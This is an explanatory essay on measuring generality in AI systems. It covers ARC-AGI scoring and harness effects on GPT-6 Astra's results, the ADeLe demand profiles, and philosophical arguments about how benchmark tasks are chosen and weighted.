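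Chollet published a test with the paper. Each task in ARC-AGI-1 has a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every task has its own rule, so memorising answers shouldn't help. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), AI scores stayed below 20% until 2024. They then rose quickly, and a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, followed in March 2025. Expert panels could solve all its tasks, but the average person who took it scored 60%.

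The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, thinks developers found a way around both versions. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that a model can generate millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the ones that worked, so that little of the real test is new to it. The foundation's evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 used the test's number code for colours in its reasoning, although nobody had told it the code or mentioned ARC.

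ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with small games that come without instructions. The player sees a grid of coloured cells, has a few possible actions, and has to discover both the rules and the goal. The games use no words, numbers or familiar symbols. Most of them are private, and the private games are deliberately unlike the public ones. Players score points for using few actions:

level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

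If a person needs 10 actions and the AI system needs 100, it scores 1%. Later levels count for more, so the five levels of a game have weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 out of 15. A system that finishes only the first three levels, with twice the human number of actions, gets 25% on each and scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15 × 25% = 10% for the game.

The foundation reports that humans can solve 100% of the games. This means that for each game, at least two of the ten people who tried it finished, so a typical person might not have finished them all. The human action count is also roughly the median among people who completed the level, which excludes those who failed. A score of 100% is therefore a higher standard than average human performance.

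### What did the rise from 0.5% show?

ARC-AGI-3 was built to expose the gap between people and machines. When it was released in March 2026, the best AI system scored 0.50%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one set-up and 99.9% in another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Within six months of its release, the test no longer showed much of a gap.

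| Model | Set-up | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Official set-up at release | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, no extended reasoning | OpenAI adapter | 96.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, high reasoning | OpenAI adapter | 99.9% |

Part of the difference comes from the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and determines what the model can remember between turns. The standard harness lets a model keep only the notes it chooses to carry forward. According to Buntz's *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (2026), OpenAI's adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning. OpenAI described a similar effect in July, before Astra's release, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The two settings keep earlier reasoning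 and condense long histories.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two models used different harnesses. On the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%. That is still a large rise, but the squaring in the score exaggerates it. If both models had finished every level at a steady pace, Sol would have needed about 3.6 times as many actions as humans and Astra about 1.3 times as many, a drop of less than two thirds, compared with an eightfold rise in the score.

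The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, and the adapter is probably closer to how people would use Astra. The adapter manages the model's memory and doesn't supply strategies for the games, unlike some earlier harnesses that researchers designed by hand for particular games. With one of those, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on one game but stayed at 0% on another, so most of the skill came from the researchers.

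Astra may have become much better at learning. The ARC Prize foundation describes it turning unfamiliar games into short sets of logical rules. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the foundation's Greg Kamradt praises how efficiently it learns to solve new environments. When the foundation launched the test, it argued that AI reasoning was tied to the subjects a model had trained on. Astra's success counts against that claim, unless its training included a lot of similar games.

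Outsiders can't rule that out without seeing the training data. The foundation warned that developers could generate large numbers of lookalike games, and it believes something similar happened with the first two versions. A private game protects against memorised solutions, but it has the same kind of grid and the same few actions as the others. A new test with a different format would help separate the explanations, since a system that had learned only this kind of game should do much worse on it.

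The low starting scores are also weaker evidence than they seemed. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes every version of ARC as "easy for humans, hard for AI". If designers choose tasks because current systems fail them, low scores are guaranteed. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo made the same objection to choosing IQ questions this way. A score of 0.5% on such tasks is little evidence of how many other new skills the system could learn. For the same reason, a system that scores near 100% has mostly overcome one chosen weakness but could still be slow to learn other things.

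### Rating tasks by what they demand

A single score also doesn't explain why a system fails. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) proposed a method called ADeLe, short for "AI evaluation with Demand Levels". It rates how much each task demands on 18 scales, such as reasoning, attention and knowledge of different sciences. Measuring how a model's success falls as each demand rises then gives the model a profile with 18 parts.

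Suppose a question requires level 3 reasoning and level 4 chemistry, and a model can usually handle reasoning up to level 5 but chemistry only up to level 2. The model will probably fail, and its profile shows that chemistry is the likely reason. It might still solve a harder reasoning problem that needs no chemistry. A test that mixes the two would give the model a middling score and hide the difference between its reasoning and chemistry abilities.

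The researchers tested the method by predicting whether 15 language models would answer individual questions correctly. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the chance that the method gives a higher probability of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. According to the ADeLe Team, the average was about 0.82 on new questions from familiar tasks, with individual models ranging from 0.78 to 0.88. On tasks the method hadn't seen, the average was about 0.80, with a range of 0.73 to 0.85.

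So a profile can predict performance on new tasks fairly well, almost as well as on familiar ones. But with an AUROC of 0.80, the predictions still rank a question the model got wrong above one it got right about a fifth of the time. The new tasks were also ones that the same 18 scales could describe. If a model failed because someone had changed the order of the answers, as can happen on MMLU, a rating of the question's subject and reasoning would probably not predict the failure. The models tested, such as GPT-4o and o1, are old, and the team accepts that the method needs updating for newer models and agents.

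Rating a benchmark's tasks can also show what it measures. The team compared the abilities that 14 benchmarks were meant to test with those they actually tested. For nine of them, including one called "Reasoning", there was no overlap. This is a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. A high score on any of those nine could easily mislead someone who relied on the benchmark's description.

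Unlike factor analysis, a profile can include abilities that every model has or every model lacks. But it doesn't measure how general a system is overall. We could count the scales on which a system passes some level, or look at its lowest results, but we would first have to decide that these 18 abilities are the right ones. They come from theories of human and animal cognition, which may not be the best basis for dividing up what machines do.

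### Keeping generality and dropping intelligence

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, think researchers should measure generality in machines instead of intelligence. Of three assumptions they find behind current tests, they keep only the one that a good system should do many things. They drop the assumptions that some fixed set of tasks can represent intelligence and that intelligence is a real property that produces success.

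Their example is a robot that has to play handball, badminton and polo. An engineer who trains it on handball and badminton may get a robot that fails at polo, and one who looks for a single "athletic intelligence" may find that none can serve all three sports. An engineer who aims for good average performance across the sports doesn't have to assume that skill transfers between them or that a single athletic ability exists. If abilities do correlate, the researchers add, overlap between the tasks could explain it, much as Godfrey Thomson argued about human tests.

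They define a model's generality as its expected performance on tasks drawn from the range it will face. Suppose a model's success rate varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Testing it on four randomly chosen tasks leaves an error of about 20/√4 = 10 points in its average, even with thousands of questions on each. With 100 tasks, the error is about 2 points. A test of generality should therefore add new kinds of task before adding more questions of the same kind.

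But two systems can have the same average for very different reasons, so Dhar and colleagues also want to measure spread across difficulty. Their formula is supposed to follow the 2021 formula, but it measures how far a system's successes are from their own average difficulty. It would give systems A and C in the table the same generality, although A solves the easy tasks and C solves only hard ones. It would also give a system that solves everything up to difficulty 10 a lower generality than one that solves everything up to 5. The 2021 formula doesn't have these problems.

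Their case against intelligence as a real property is only partly convincing. They show that models that do well on ARC don't always get high ratings from users, so ARC doesn't measure everything people want from a model. But the ADeLe profiles, which are based on the assumption that models have underlying abilities, can predict results on individual questions in new tasks, and an average score can't. The assumption is worth keeping because it improves predictions, whether or not we call the abilities intelligence.

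### Who chooses the tasks?

An average over tasks requires someone to decide how much each task counts. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that any such decision is arbitrary, because there are too many possible goals and environments and no correct way to sort them into types or weigh one type against another. They write that for any scale that gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, another scale that is about equally plausible will give a very different result.

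Suppose one system scores 90 on text tasks and 30 on image tasks, and another scores 50 on text and 60 on images. If both kinds of task count equally, the first system has the higher average, 60 to 55. If images count twice as much as text, the second does, by about 57 to 50.

Choosing tasks that people are good at doesn't solve the problem of measuring generality. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that humans can't sense electric fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and that nearly all our plans would fail in the deep sea. We seem general partly because we judge generality by tasks and environments that suit us. They expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", which is far better than people at some tasks and makes mistakes on others that hardly any person would make.

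Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that one bizarre failure is weak evidence against a system's generality and that a high IQ score is weak evidence for it. One of their examples is software that recognises objects in pictures. Researchers can make it give a ridiculous answer by altering a picture in a way people can't see, and critics have taken this as proof that the software understands nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that people fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes that humans lack general intelligence.

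Their argument about weights is right in general, but it matters less in some comparisons than others. If one system is better than another at every task, it ranks higher whatever the weights are. And if abilities correlate strongly, even very different choices of tasks give similar results. Suppose we split ten tests into two groups of five and average each group. The two averages correlate at 0.92 if every pair of tests correlates at 0.7, roughly as among language models, but at only 0.36 if every pair correlates at 0.1, as among the game-playing programs. An overall score can therefore be fairly reliable for ranking language models but nearly meaningless for comparing a language model with a self-driving car.

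Another reply is to choose the tasks for a stated purpose. Chilson and Schwitzgebel leave room for this, since they say general intelligence is always relative to the goals and environments of interest. If 80% of a clinic's work is text and 20% is images, the first system in the example scores 78 and the second 52. For a warehouse with the opposite mix, the scores are 42 and 58. The clinic and the warehouse should buy different systems, and neither has to decide which is more intelligent. They could also give extra weight to tasks where a mistake would be expensive or dangerous.

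This works less well for a system that millions of people will use for things its developers haven't thought of, though a measure of generality would be most useful for such a system. Developers could draw test tasks at random from users' requests, and draw new ones as the requests change. But people mostly ask for things they already think the system can do, so the sample would leave out many of the tasks it fails.
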